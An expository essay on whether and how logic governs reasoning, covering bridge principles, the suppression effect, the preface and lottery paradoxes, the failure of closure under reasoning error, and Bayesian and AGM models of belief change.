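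These choices give eighteen principles (three strengths, two polarities, three scopes). Each can apply to every entailment, or only to those the reasoner knows about. Three of them show how much the choices matter:

1. **Believe what follows.** If your beliefs entail something, you ought to believe it. (Narrow scope, any entailment.)
2. **Don't deny what you know follows.** If you know that some premises entail a conclusion, you ought not to believe the premises while disbelieving the conclusion. (Wide scope, known entailments.)
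3. **Count what follows as supported.** If you know that your beliefs entail something, you have a reason to believe it. (Narrow scope, known entailments.)

The table applies them to Harman's cases and to a theorem of arithmetic whose shortest proof from the axioms has more steps than there are protons in the visible universe.

| Case | Believe what follows | Don't deny what you know follows | Count what follows as supported |
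|---|---|---|---|
| Dry streets | You ought to believe they are wet | You ought to change one of your beliefs | You have a reason to believe they are wet, which your eyes outweigh |
| "It rained or pigs can fly" | You ought to believe it | You needn't believe it | You have a reason to believe it, though no need to bother |
| Theorem with the vast proof | You ought to believe it | You needn't believe it | You have no such reason, since you don't know it follows |
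| The heap | You ought to believe one grain is a heap | You ought to change one of your beliefs | You have a reason to believe one grain is a heap, which others outweigh |

The principle "Believe what follows from your beliefs" gives the wrong answer in each of these cases. Broome also noticed that, since every proposition entails itself, the principle implies that you ought to believe whatever you already believe, even if you formed the belief carelessly.

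The principle "Count what follows as supported" has a milder form of the same defect, because a careless belief would give you a reason for itself. It also seems too weak. Someone who firmly believes the premises of a simple argument, sees that the conclusion follows, and denies it anyway has done something worse than neglect one reason among many. Harman himself accepted something close to this principle, the Principle of Immediate Implication, according to which the fact that your beliefs immediately imply something *can be* a reason to believe it. The words "can be" and "immediately" protect it from most counterexamples but leave it unclear when the reason exists.

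The principle "Don't deny what you know follows" does best, and it conflicts with Harman's view only in the paradox of the heap. However, MacFarlane worried about restricting principles to known entailments. People study logic partly to find out how they already ought to revise their beliefs, but under the restricted principle, someone who never studies logic has fewer obligations.

### Guiding, evaluating and blaming

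Whether that worry is serious depends on what we want the principle for. Steinberger (2019), in *Three ways in which logic might be normative*, illustrates this with a utilitarian who thinks the right act is the one that produces the most happiness. You lend a friend your bicycle to ride to work, and she dies in an accident on the way. The utilitarian will count the loan as wrong but won't blame you, since you couldn't have known she would die. For the same reason, you couldn't have used the utilitarian's standard to decide whether to lend the bicycle. So a standard for evaluating acts may be useless as a guide to action and unfair as a basis for blame.

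Steinberger distinguishes the same roles for bridge principles. As evaluations, they can apply to every entailment, known or not. The beliefs about the heap can't all be true, so they fall short of an ideal even if nobody has noticed. As directives, which a person is supposed to follow, they can only use the entailments she takes to hold, and they mustn't require her to form many trivial beliefs. Principles for praise and blame fall in between, because they depend on what we can reasonably expect of someone. A teacher can fault a beginner in logic for missing a proof he has the tools to find, but not for failing an exercise that uses methods he hasn't learned.

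Steinberger concludes that Harman and his critics have been answering different questions. Harman wanted advice that a reasoner could take, whereas the philosopher Hartry Field, who defended a bridge principle against him, was setting a standard for evaluation, so both could be right. The distinction also removes much of the difficulty about ignorance. A person who knows no logic falls short of the ideal when her beliefs conflict, but she isn't to blame and can't yet do anything about it.

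Steinberger suggests that, for directives, we have reasons to respect the entailments we take to hold. These reasons are close to decisive when only a few beliefs are involved, and much weaker when there are very many. This fits the window case, where the woman plainly ought to change something. It doesn't explain Harman's advice about the heap, which involves only three beliefs. People there seem to be excused because they have no idea which belief is false, and if they gave one up at random, they would probably give up a true one.

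### Requirements on states and on steps

Wide-scope principles amount to structural requirements, since they rule out combinations of attitudes. In *Veritism and the Normativity of Logic*, Shoaibi calls this the most natural way to spell out the idea that logic governs thought. Shoaibi adds that most attempts to explain why such requirements hold appeal to the idea that belief aims at the truth. That idea explains why an inconsistent set of beliefs can't be perfect, but not why a person should always give up inconsistency, since a large inconsistent set may contain far more truths than a small consistent one.

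A stronger requirement would also rule out believing the premises while having no opinion about the conclusion. Broome adds the proviso that such a requirement applies only if you care whether the conclusion is true, so it doesn't require you to clutter your mind with conclusions you don't care about. Someone choosing shoes cares whether the streets are wet, so she is incoherent if she believes the two premises and has no view about the streets. Someone staying in bed all day may have the same gap without being incoherent. Harman put a similar condition on adding beliefs. McHugh objects only to using the proviso to explain good steps, so the proviso can still be part of an account of coherence.

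Niko Kolodny objected to treating such requirements as guides to reasoning. In "Why Be Rational?" (2005) he distinguished requirements on a person's state at a given time from requirements on the process by which she changes it. The person who believes that she ought to exercise but doesn't intend to can satisfy a wide-scope requirement equally well by forming the intention or by dropping the belief. But she can't properly reason from her lack of the intention to dropping the belief. Kolodny concluded that the requirements on processes usually have narrow scope.

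The objection is weaker when all the attitudes are beliefs. The woman at the window has three beliefs that can't all be true, and she can properly infer from any two of them that the third is false. We should expect this if the requirement has wide scope. If she instead believes the premises but has no view about the streets, she can't infer from that that it didn't rain, because having no view isn't a premise. Unless she finds some reason to doubt a premise, she can only reason to the conclusion.

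Defenders of wide scope can also accept that a requirement on mental states isn't meant to guide anyone's next step, but they then need a separate account of good steps, such as Broome's basing permissions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats wide-scope principles as most plausibly about attitudes at a single time. On this view, a reasoner who violates the requirement can tell from it that she must change something, but she has to consult her evidence to decide what.

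Kolodny asked why we need the coherence requirement if the evidence already determines what to believe. Suppose someone believes both that it rained and that it didn't. Her evidence can't sufficiently support both, so at least one belief would be a mistake even if she didn't hold the other. She could restore coherence by dropping the well-supported belief and keeping the badly supported one, but there is nothing admirable in that. Kolodny thinks caring about coherence for its own sake is a fetish for mental tidiness.

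There are three main replies:

- Broome points out that this assumes that evidence never leaves a choice. If the evidence sometimes permitted either of two opposite beliefs, someone could have permissible grounds for each and still be wrong to hold both.
- Worsnip argues that people can have misleading evidence about their evidence. Suppose the clues support the butler's guilt, but experts whom a detective has good reason to trust tell her that they don't. If she follows the clues on the one question and the experts on the other, she will believe that the butler did it and also that her evidence doesn't support this. These beliefs clash, although she seems to have followed her evidence on each question.
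- Even if only evidence matters, logic could govern the evidence. If one proposition entails another, then arguably whatever counts in favour of the first counts in favour of the second. Logic would then affect what we ought to believe, but indirectly.

Worsnip's case is the strongest of these, because the person in it can't find the fault by checking each belief separately. Kolodny and his opponents would give the woman at the window much the same advice. She should ask how good her grounds are for the rain, the conditional and the dry streets, and give up whichever belief is worst supported.

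### When people refuse to draw the conclusion

Seeing dry streets is a reason to deny the conclusion. A reasoner can also have a reason merely to withhold judgment, and the psychologist Ruth Byrne showed how readily people do this. In *Suppressing valid inferences with conditionals* (1989), she gave participants two premises about a student: if she has an essay to write, she will study late in the library, and she has an essay to write. Virtually all participants agreed that she will study late in the library. Another version added the premise that if the library stays open, she will study late in the library. Only 38% then thought that the conclusion followed, as Cariani and Rips report in *Conditionals, Context, and the Suppression Effect*. Yet in classical logic, adding a premise can't make a valid argument invalid.

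Later experiments found the same pattern with other material. When people read that if it was raining, Alicia got wet, and that it was raining, nearly everyone concludes that Alicia got wet. If they also read that if she forgot her umbrella, she got wet, only about half accept the conclusion, based on the median across the studies Cariani and Rips collected. But if the extra premise is that if she fell into the pond, she got wet, acceptance hardly drops. The two longer arguments have the same form, and Byrne took the difference between such arguments to show that people's use of modus ponens depends on content as well as form. The umbrella premise reminds people that an umbrella could have kept Alicia dry in the rain, while the pond premise only adds another way she could have got wet.

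Instead, reading about the pond reduces a fallacy that many people commit, which is to infer from "if it was raining, Alicia got wet" and "Alicia got wet" that it was raining. There is less evidence for this effect, but it suggests that participants think about how things could turn out, and that this often improves their reasoning.

*How knowledge interferes with reasoning* (Neth and Beller, 1999) treats withholding modus ponens after reading about the library's hours as a failure to draw a valid inference. In the paper's example, Ann visits the Guggenheim if she is in New York, she visits it if it is still open, and she is in New York. It follows from these premises that she visits the Guggenheim, so a participant who accepts both conditionals but denies that this follows has made a mistake.

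Some participants, though, may be answering Harman's question about what to believe. Learning that the student's plans depend on the library staying open is a good reason to doubt the unqualified claim that she will study there if she has an essay. Someone who doubts it sensibly gives up a premise, though the experimenter didn't ask about that. This can't be the whole explanation, because the effect also occurs when experimenters explicitly ask people whether the conclusion must be true if the premises are.

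Cariani and Rips offer an explanation that fits those instructions better. On their theory, "if A then B" is true when B holds in every situation people are considering in which A holds. At first people consider only ordinary rainy days, and on all of those Alicia gets wet. When they read about the umbrella, they start to consider rainy days on which she has it, and the first conditional no longer holds in every situation they are considering. They then stop accepting the conclusion because they no longer accept one of the premises in the sense they originally gave it.

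If this is right, most people who withhold the conclusion are neither rejecting modus ponens nor being incoherent. They don't claim that Alicia stayed dry, so they don't deny anything they know follows. They would violate Broome's stronger requirement only if they still believed, in the same sense, that she gets wet whenever it rains.

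## Counting the risk that premises pass to a conclusion

Suppose the woman who remembers rain in the night hasn't looked out of the window yet and has no reason to give up either premise. She concludes that the streets are wet. But she isn't certain of either premise, because she was half asleep when she heard the rain and she knows that streets sometimes dry before morning. How confident should she be in her conclusion?

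The philosopher Ernest Adams found a simple limit. Define the uncertainty of a proposition as 1 minus its probability, so that a premise with a probability of 0.9 has an uncertainty of 0.1. Adams and Levine show that the uncertainty of a validly drawn conclusion can't exceed the sum of the uncertainties of the premises. The proof is short:

1. If an argument is valid, its conclusion is false only when at least one premise is false.
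2. The probability that at least one premise is false is no greater than the sum of the probabilities that each is false. (It is smaller if two premises might be false together, since the sum counts that case twice.)
3. So the probability that the conclusion is false is no greater than that sum.

If the woman gives each of the two premises a probability of 0.9, their uncertainties add up to 0.2, so she should be at least 0.8 confident that the streets are wet.

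We can be more exact if we decide what "if" means. On one popular view, her confidence that the streets are wet if it rained is a conditional probability, her confidence in wet streets supposing that it rained. The probability that it rained and the streets are wet is then 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. There is also a 0.1 probability that it didn't rain, and the streets could be wet in that case too (perhaps a cleaning truck came by), which adds between 0 and 0.1. So her confidence in the conclusion should be between 0.81 and 0.91. In general, if the premise has probability y and the conclusion has probability x given the premise, the conclusion's probability is between xy and xy + 1 − y.

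The range is wide when the premise is doubtful. In an example from *Uncertain deduction and conditional reasoning* (Evans, Thompson and Over, 2015), you are 0.8 confident that a journal will accept Dr Adler's paper if she sends it there, but only 0.5 confident that she will send it there. Otherwise she will send it to a journal you know nothing about. Your confidence that one of the two journals will accept her paper can then be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.9.

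### Do people stay within the limits?

Evans and colleagues tested this with 46 students at a Canadian university. The students rated the probability of statements about Canada in the next ten years, for example that if more people use sunscreen, there will be fewer cases of skin cancer. Half rated 48 such conditionals, and the statements they contain, in separate random lists. The other half saw the same statements arranged as arguments, with the word "given" above the premises and "therefore" above the conclusion. The researchers then used each student's ratings of the premises to calculate where the rating of the conclusion should fall.

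Students who saw the arguments obeyed Adams's rule 87% of the time, compared with 82% for the others. This part of the analysis used only the 24 more believable conditionals, because the rule permits any conclusion when the premises are doubtful enough. Fewer answers fell within the narrower range based on conditional probability: 62% for students who saw the arguments and 51% for the others.

These figures overstate how well the students did, since even a random answer often falls inside a wide range. On the narrower range, students who saw the arguments beat random answers by about nine percentage points, and the others by less than two. Both groups did better than chance on modus ponens but worse on modus tollens, where people reason from dry streets to no rain. This may be partly because modus tollens ends in a negation, and the students gave negations too little probability. On average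 they rated a statement at 0.52 and its negation at 0.39, though the two should add up to 1.

The sample was small, but the difference between the groups suggests that people adjust their confidence in a conclusion when they can see which premises it comes from. They still often adjust it by the wrong amount, even with only two premises.

### The author and the ticket-holder

If four premises each have a probability of 0.99, a conclusion that follows from them has a probability of at least 0.96. Adams and Levine point out that people who reason from only two, three or four probable premises are unlikely to reach a very improbable conclusion. But the conclusion's possible range of probabilities widens as premises are added. The conjunction of two claims at 0.99 each must have a probability between 0.98 and 0.99, whereas for a hundred such claims the range is from 0 to 0.99. Wallmann and Kleiter's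 *Degradation in Probability Logic* studies this widening in several forms of inference.

*The Paradox of the Preface* (Makinson, 1965) discusses a mathematics textbook whose author thanked his colleagues for their help and then admitted that the book still contained errors. Such an author believes each statement in the book, or he wouldn't have written it. But readers have found mistakes in his earlier books, so he also has good reason to believe that at least one statement in this one is false. He knows these beliefs can't all be true, yet he seems rational.

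Suppose the book makes 100 independent claims and the author is 0.99 confident of each. The probability that they are all true is 0.99^100, or about 0.37, so he should think it more likely than not that the book contains a mistake. With 300 claims, the probability that they are all true is about 0.05, so he can be as confident that there is a mistake as people are of many things they believe. If the claims were not independent, for example because they all rested on a single experiment, they might well be true or false together, and the whole book could be almost as likely to be true as any one claim in it.

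*Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes* (Makinson, 2012) recounts the lottery paradox, due to the philosopher Henry Kyburg. Kyburg imagined a fair lottery with a million tickets and one prize. The probability that ticket 1 will lose is 0.999999, so if high probability is ever enough for rational belief, it is rational to believe that ticket 1 will lose. The same goes for every other ticket. Together, these beliefs imply that no ticket will win, although we know that one will. The paradox doesn't require independence. The risk to the conclusion is as large as Adams's rule permits, since a million uncertainties of one in a million add up to 1 and the conclusion is certainly false.

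Both cases count against a principle that many philosophers find attractive, the closure of justified belief. Schechter's *Rational Self-Doubt and the Failure of Closure* states it roughly as follows: if you competently deduce a conclusion from justified beliefs, and those beliefs remain justified throughout, your belief in the conclusion is justified. (The beliefs must remain justified because someone may see that the conclusion is implausible and so lose her justification for a premise.) The deduction "Ticket 1 will lose, ticket 2 will lose, and so on, so they will all lose" is fully competent.

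### What to give up

Three principles lead to the trouble, and each is plausible by itself:

- **High probability.** It is rational to believe a proposition that is probable enough, even if it isn't certain. This is half of what philosophers call the Lockean thesis.
- **Conjunction.** If it is rational to believe each of two propositions, it is rational to believe both together.
- **Consistency.** It is never rational to believe a contradiction.

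Douven, in *Lotteries, Knowledge, and Rational Belief*, presents the lottery paradox as a conflict between principles of these kinds.

Kyburg, who joked that people who insist on conjunction suffer from "conjunctivitis", rejected it, as does the philosopher David Christensen. On this view, the ticket-holder can believe of each ticket that it will lose without believing that they will all lose. She never has to believe a contradiction, but her beliefs still can't all be true.

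One problem is that the principle's failure affects ordinary reasoning too. Suppose that rational belief requires a confidence of at least 0.9. The woman who is 0.9 confident of each premise about the rain may then believe both and see that they entail that the streets are wet, yet be only 0.81 confident of that conclusion, which is too low for belief. Defenders can reply that this happens only when confidence in the premises is close to the threshold or there are many premises. Makinson suggests that we keep conjunction as a "lossy" rule, which we may use as long as we track how much error it can introduce.

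Another worry is that if inconsistent beliefs can be rational, nothing seems wrong with the woman who believes that it rained, that rain means wet streets, and that the streets are dry. Adams's rule helps answer this. Inconsistent beliefs entail a contradiction, which has an uncertainty of 1, so their uncertainties must add up to at least 1. If there are three beliefs, at least one has a probability of two thirds or less, and she should find out which. If there are a thousand, each can have a probability of 0.999. An inconsistency among a few beliefs therefore shows that at least one is poorly supported, but an inconsistency among thousands doesn't. This helps explain why, as Steinberger suggested, our reasons to respect logic get weaker as the number of beliefs grows.

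Other philosophers reject the principle about high probability instead. The strictest version of this view is that we should believe only what is certain. Kyburg replied that this would leave us with almost no beliefs about the world. A milder version is that we can believe uncertain things, but not merely because the odds favour them. The ticket-holder should then believe only that her ticket will *very probably* lose. This has some appeal, because it would be odd for her to check the result if she simply believed that the ticket would lose. But she would believe the result printed in a newspaper, and newspapers surely make mistakes more often than once in a million times. So defenders of this view need to explain why a newspaper can justify belief when much better odds can't. Schechter thinks the view requires an implausible scepticism about statistical evidence.

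The milder view also doesn't help with the preface, because the author's grounds for each claim are ordinary ones, such as calculations and observations. To keep both conjunction and consistency, we could say that he isn't justified in believing each claim. But anyone's beliefs would make a list long enough to raise the same problem, so few people would be justified in believing much. Or we could say that he shouldn't believe the book contains a mistake, even though readers found mistakes in his other books. He would then be entitled to believe that everything in the book is true while being 95% confident that something in it is false. Some philosophers accept a conclusion like this, but it seems worse than giving up conjunction.

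Makinson himself proposed in 1965 that each of the author's beliefs is rational but the set as a whole is not, so the author must change his beliefs to have a rational set. Makinson called this implication "perhaps unwelcome", and it is hard to see what change would help. If the author drops one claim and keeps the rest, his beliefs become consistent, but they entail that the dropped claim is false. He has no reason to think it false, because it was as well supported as the others.

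Wedgwood (2012), in *Justified inference*, avoids the choice by treating beliefs as degrees of confidence. On his account, competent inference always puts a rational thinker in a position to form a rational attitude to the conclusion, but how confident she should be depends on everything else she believes. She should be slightly less confident that tickets 1 and 2 will both lose than that ticket 1 will lose. When the conclusion is that every ticket will lose, she should be certain that it is false. This position is consistent, but closure was supposed to guarantee that people could believe what they deduced, and on Wedgwood's view they may have to disbelieve it.

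### Mistakes in the deducing itself

All these cases depend on combining premises. A conclusion deduced from a single premise must be at least as probable as the premise, because it is true whenever the premise is. So it seems that we could give up closure for many premises and keep it for one, but Schechter and Lasonen-Aarnio both argue that this won't work, because people make mistakes when they reason.

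Suppose you work through a 200-step deduction in which each step starts from the line before, and you have an independent 99% chance of getting each step right. The probability that you get them all right is only about 13%, even if you are certain of the first line.

Lasonen-Aarnio (2008), in *Single Premise Deduction and Risk*, makes the point about knowledge. Competence at deduction can't require that there is no chance of error, or no human being would be competent. The risk that the premise is false can then combine with the risk of a slip. Her example involves a person who correctly believes that in a week he will be about 175.9 cm tall. Someone has given him a hormone that has a 10% chance of making him grow by at least a centimetre before then. To join a basketball team, he has to say which one-centimetre interval his height will be in, and he deduces that it will be between 175 and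 176 cm. There is also a 10% chance that he will make a mistake in this deduction and pick the wrong interval. The two risks are independent, which gives four possibilities:

| | The premise is true | The premise is false |
|---|---|---|
| He deduces correctly | 81% | 9% |
| He makes a mistake | 9% | 1% |

Suppose that to know something, a person must avoid error in at least 90% of the situations that could easily have arisen. His premise passes this test, and if we apply the same standard to deduction, his reasoning is competent. But he reaches a true belief about the interval in only 81% of these situations, so he doesn't know the conclusion. The figures are artificial, but any view that tolerates a small risk and not a larger one faces the same problem.

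Lasonen-Aarnio also describes a long chain of deductions that starts from a mathematical truth. The person happens to make no mistakes and reaches another truth, but the chance of a mistake along the way was high, so it seems to be luck that the final belief is true. The risk is in the past by then, but someone who reaches the top of a dangerous cliff is still lucky not to have fallen. She concludes that closure for one premise and closure for many should be accepted or rejected together. She thinks the most obvious repair is to require that the combined risk from the premises and the deduction be small enough.

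Schechter argues for a similar conclusion about justified belief, but his argument depends on how confident you should be that you have made a mistake, not on the objective chance of one. After hundreds of steps, you should think you have probably made a mistake somewhere, so it would be irresponsible to believe the final conclusion. But you started with a justified belief, and every step was simple and competent, so closure must fail at some step, even though that step has only one premise. Restricting closure to cases where you have no evidence that you made a mistake doesn't avoid the problem, because you have no such evidence about any particular step. Schechter explains the failure by arguing that your rational confidence drops very slightly with each step.

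One reply is that you are justified in believing the conclusion, and your doubts only prevent you from being justified in believing *that you are justified*. Schechter answers with a case from the philosopher Adam Elga. A pilot calculates which way to turn, then realises that at this altitude she may well have hypoxia, a lack of oxygen that impairs reasoning without the person noticing. In fact she is fine and her calculation is correct, but it would still be irresponsible to turn the plane without checking. The natural explanation is that she isn't justified in being so confident of the answer.

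Wedgwood defends the opposite view, that competent inference is always rational, even when you have misleading evidence that you are reasoning badly. He accepts that evidence that your eyesight is unreliable can make it irrational to believe what you see. But that evidence concerns how your experience is connected to the outside world, and your mental process could be the same whether or not your eyes were working. Misleading evidence that you are reasoning fallaciously gives you a false view of the mental process itself. Wedgwood thinks the rationality of an inference depends on what that process really is, not on what you have reason to think it is. A perfectly rational pilot would therefore go on trusting her calculation, though people like us may be well advised to take such warnings seriously.

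Schechter asks what a responsible person should do when she can't tell from the inside whether she has reasoned well. Wedgwood agrees that she may do best to heed the warning, but they still disagree about whether the pilot who ignores it has a rational belief. Schechter's verdict that the belief isn't rational seems better, because the pilot would have been just as sure of a wrong answer. Long deductions are also a problem for Wedgwood, because nobody can keep 200 steps in mind at once. A person who asks whether the last line follows from the first has to rely on memory, and Wedgwood accepts that evidence against our memory can defeat beliefs based on it. He could reply that once we believe a line, our belief no longer depends on remembering how we proved it.

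Mathematicians routinely rely on long proofs, and Schechter points out that they usually check them extensively, comparing the results with examples and with what experts find plausible. If a second reading of the 200 steps catches 99% of the mistakes, the probability that a mistake remains falls from about 0.87 to about 0.02.

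## Telling inference from updating on new evidence

Adams's rule applies at a single moment. It limits how far the woman's confidence in wet streets can fall below her confidence in rain and in the conditional. But her confidence in rain can change, for example when a neighbour mentions a storm, and then her view about the streets should change too. Philosophers have two standard models of such changes, one for degrees of confidence and one for plain belief. Both have the form that van Fraassen gave for such theories in *Rational Belief and Probability Kinematics* (1980), with states, possible inputs from experience, and something that governs the change from one state to the next.

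### Changing one's confidence

The Bayesian model represents a thinker as having a credence in every proposition, with credences that obey the laws of probability. Her conditional credence in C given A is her credence in the conjunction of A and C, divided by her credence in A.

Suppose the woman starts 0.5 confident that it rained. She is 0.9 confident of wet streets given rain, and 0.2 confident of wet streets given no rain, since a cleaning truck may have come by. Her credence in wet streets should be 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.55.

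The simplest rule for changing credences is conditionalization. If someone becomes certain of E and learns nothing else, her new credence in any H should equal her old credence in H given E. If the woman looks out and becomes certain that the streets are dry, her new credence in rain should be her old credence in rain and dry streets, 0.05, divided by her old credence in dry streets, 0.45. Her credence in rain therefore drops from 0.5 to about 0.11.

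People are seldom certain of their evidence, so the philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a more general rule:

new credence in H = (old credence in H given E × new credence in E) + (old credence in H given not-E × new credence in not-E)

Suppose the neighbour's remark makes the woman 0.9 confident that it rained. Her new credence in wet streets should be 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.83. If the remark had made her certain of rain, the second term would have been zero and her new credence would have been 0.9, as conditionalization requires.

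Jeffrey's rule follows from the laws of probability if her credences conditional on E and on not-E don't change, an assumption called rigidity. The laws alone require her new credence in wet streets to be the weighted sum of her *new* conditional credences. Rigidity lets us use her old ones instead.

### Changing one's beliefs

The standard model for plain belief is AGM, which Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published in 1985. It represents a thinker's beliefs as a set of propositions that includes everything that follows from them. The model takes a new proposition to accept and returns a new set. If the proposition is consistent with the old beliefs, the thinker adds it along with everything that now follows. If not, she first gives up enough beliefs that its negation no longer follows, and then adds it.

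For example, when the woman at the window sees dry streets, she must give up her belief that the streets are wet. She must also give up either her belief about the rain or the conditional linking rain to wet streets, because her belief set includes everything that follows from the two together. The model ranks her beliefs by how firmly she holds them, and she keeps whichever of these two she holds more firmly.

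Sturgeon argues that the model's main rule works nothing like rational change of belief in ordinary life. His fridge case is a good test, because the right conclusion about the oranges depends on where the belief that the fridge contains apples or oranges came from, and a set of beliefs contains no record of which belief rests on which. We can get the right answer by giving people with different histories different orderings, but we choose those orderings by looking at how each person's beliefs depend on one another, which the model leaves out.

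The original model also implies that someone who gives up a belief and later accepts it again recovers every belief given up with it. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson imagines a man who reads in a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, and believes it. A friend tells him that the book is a novel, so he stops believing that Cleopatra had any children. Then a reliable source tells him that she had a child. The model requires him to go back to believing that she had a son and a daughter, but he shouldn't.

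### What produces the change

Both models are kinematic, since they compare the state before a change with the state after it. Inference is dynamic, because whether someone has inferred a conclusion depends on what led her to it. Sturgeon concludes that Jeffrey's rule is not a rule of inference.

Two women could each raise their credence in rain from 0.5 to 0.9 and their credence in wet streets from 0.55 to 0.83. The first could do so by believing her neighbour's report of rain and working out what it means for the streets, and the second by swallowing a drug that happens to reset both credences at once. They would conform to Jeffrey's rule equally well, but only the first would have inferred anything.

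Three separate things happen to the first woman. She hears the neighbour, she becomes more confident that it rained, and she brings her view of the streets into line. In a note to *When Epistemic Models Misfire* (2023), Sturgeon says that conditionalization and Jeffrey's rule are ways of restoring coherence after the second of these, the initial reaction to news, has upset it. They don't prescribe that reaction, so a person can satisfy the rules while responding terribly to the world. Alvin Plantinga imagined a climber whose beliefs stop changing while he is on a mountain ledge. His friends take him to the opera, and he still believes that he is on the ledge. His opinions are as coherent as before, and since none of them has changed, Jeffrey's rule has nothing to correct.

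Conditionalization requires certainty in the evidence, so it doesn't give the right reaction to fallible evidence. If it looks as if there is a dog in front of you, and your eyes sometimes deceive you, you shouldn't be certain that there is a dog. Sturgeon grants that every proposition gives itself the greatest possible support, but he denies that anyone can use this self-support to form an opinion, just as nobody can settle a question with an argument that has the answer among its premises. He says it is an open problem what credence a person should have in fallible evidence. Jeffrey's rule doesn't address this problem, because it starts from the new credence, however the thinker came by it.

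### Conditional credences that stay put

Sturgeon also objects that, in the Bayesian model, conditional credence never changes and a rational change of view never begins with a conditional credence.

The first complaint needs qualifying, because rigidity keeps fixed only credences conditional on the propositions where the change begins. When the neighbour mentions the storm, the woman's credence in wet streets given rain stays at 0.9, but her credence in rain given wet streets rises from about 0.82 to 0.98.

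Even so, rigidity can give bad results. Sturgeon discusses Dorothy Edgington's case of a burglar who plans to check a house for an alarm and break in only if there isn't one. Beforehand, her credence that she will break in might be 0.05 given an alarm and 0.95 given none. She looks, becomes 0.9 confident that there is no alarm, and decides to break in. She should now think it very likely that she will break in even given an alarm, because she would have overlooked it. As David Lewis explained, an alarm could deter her only while she was looking, and she has finished looking. But if the change began with her opinion about the alarm, Jeffrey's rule keeps her credence that she will break in given an alarm at 0.05.

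Sturgeon thinks the problem arises because seeing the house changed the observer's opinion about the alarm and also made her aware that she had formed it from how the house looked. A Bayesian can accept this and add that awareness to the input. The rule then gives the right result, but only after someone has worked out everything the experience changed.

A similar problem arises without any self-awareness. Suppose the woman learns that the streets are wet by watching a truck hose them down. If she conditionalizes only on "the streets are wet", her credence in rain jumps from 0.5 to 0.82, which is absurd. The usual remedy is to conditionalize on everything she learned, including the truck. Yablo (2026), in *Fine-Grained Evidence*, instead argues for non-rigid updating when learning that something is true also changes our view of what makes it true. He generalizes Jeffrey's rule so that learning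 can affect both our credence in a claim and our view of what makes it true.

The second complaint is about conditional news. In Bas van Fraassen's example, a lost soldier, Judy Benjamin, thinks she is equally likely to be in Red or Blue territory. Each territory has two equally likely areas, one of them a headquarters area. A radio message informs her that *if* she is in Red territory, the odds are three to one that she is in its headquarters area. Her credence in Red should apparently stay at 0.5, with 0.375 on the headquarters area and 0.125 on the other. Jeffrey's rule doesn't yield this, because the message gives her no new credence in any unconditional proposition. One well-known generalisation selects, from the credences that fit the message, those closest to her old ones on a standard measure of information. It makes her about 0.53 confident that she is in Blue territory, although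 the message wasn't about Blue territory.

Fred's news about Nadia's house guests is more ordinary. It makes it less likely that she is at home given that the lights are on, and for that reason he lowers his confidence that she is at home.

Bayesians can answer that the change really begins with a plain proposition, such as "headquarters sent this message" or "Nadia has guests", which the thinker conditionalizes on. This works if Fred already had a credence in Nadia's being at home given both lights and guests. An ideal thinker would have one, but Fred may never have thought about guests until someone mentioned them.

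A more ambitious version of the answer uses an ur-prior, a single set of credences from which a thinker's credences at any time follow by conditionalizing on all her evidence so far. Her conditional credences can then change as her evidence grows, while the ur-prior stays fixed. Comesaña (2023), in *On Sturgeon's "The Rational Mind"*, points out that a person's actual credences don't determine a unique ur-prior, but we could identify one if we knew how she would have reacted to every possible course of evidence. This greatly weakens the first complaint. The model still isn't an account of inference, because even a complete list of how someone would react doesn't explain why she reacts that way.

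### Conditional commitment

Sturgeon's solution is to treat a conditional commitment as an attitude in its own right. Unlike ordinary confidence, which relates a thinker to one proposition, conditional confidence relates her to two. She takes one for granted and gives some degree of credence to the other. He calls this a restricted-vision approach. Roughly, the woman considers only the situations in which it rained and asks how likely wet streets are in them.

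He supports this with two cases. In the first, a commanding officer tells you that 5% of the commandos will land in area A of a drop zone, and that 4% will land in the part of A where death is certain. The rest of A is safe. Someone asks how likely a commando is to die if she lands in A, and you work out that the answer is 80%. Before that, you had both credences, and so the ratio between them, but no view about how likely she was to die if she landed in A. If the conditional credence were just the ratio, you would already have had it.

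The second case goes in the other direction. An oracle will choose Fritz's exam topic at random from three easy topics and two hard ones. Fritz has a 90% chance of passing on an easy topic and 30% on a hard one. How likely is he to pass?

1. You are 0.6 confident of an easy topic, and 0.9 confident of a pass given an easy topic, so you become 0.54 confident of an easy topic and a pass.
2. You are 0.4 confident of a hard topic, and 0.3 confident of a pass given a hard one, so you become 0.12 confident of a hard topic and a pass.
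3. He passes only in one of these two ways, so you become 0.66 confident that he will pass.

Here you form an unconditional credence partly from conditional ones. A Bayesian could reply that you had all these credences implicitly from the start. That is reasonable for an ideal thinker, but it leaves out how you worked out the answer, which a theory of inference needs to explain.

If conditional commitment is a separate attitude, new evidence can change it first. Judy can directly adopt a credence of 0.75 that she is in the headquarters area given that she is in Red territory, and Fred can lower his confidence that Nadia is at home given the lights. This answers both complaints, but we still need a norm for how much such an attitude should change and what else should change with it.

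Sturgeon also argues that modus ponens arguments in thought specify obligatory paths forward, rather than working as logical syllogisms. Someone who accepts that the streets are wet given rain, and then accepts that it is raining, has to go on to accept that the streets are wet. This is compatible with Harman's point that she could give up a premise after seeing dry streets, if she can also abandon the conditional commitment.

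Sturgeon takes two results to show that a conditional commitment, such as "if it rained, the streets are wet", is not an attitude to a single proposition, and that it has no essential tie to how people should change their minds. Lewis proved that, except in trivial cases, no proposition has a probability that equals the conditional probability of wet streets given rain whatever credences the thinker has. Gärdenfors proved that, except in trivial cases, the AGM principles conflict with the idea that someone believes a conditional exactly when revising her beliefs to include its "if" part would lead her to believe the rest.

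The match between model and mind matters so much here because Sturgeon assumes that a formal model of rationality is fully acceptable only if it matches what it models. Friedman (2022), in *Committed neutrality in the rational mind*, wonders whether he is then too lenient with the Bayesian model, which represents thinkers who have an opinion about everything, know all of logic and never forget. Someone who rejects the assumption can keep the ratio account as a description of ideal credences without taking it to describe actual psychology.

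### Reasoning with degrees of confidence

The exam case seems to show that people can reason with degrees of confidence. But theories of reasoning have dealt almost entirely with plain beliefs and intentions. In *Can there be reasoning with degrees of belief?*, Staffel (2012) asks whether there is any good reason for this.

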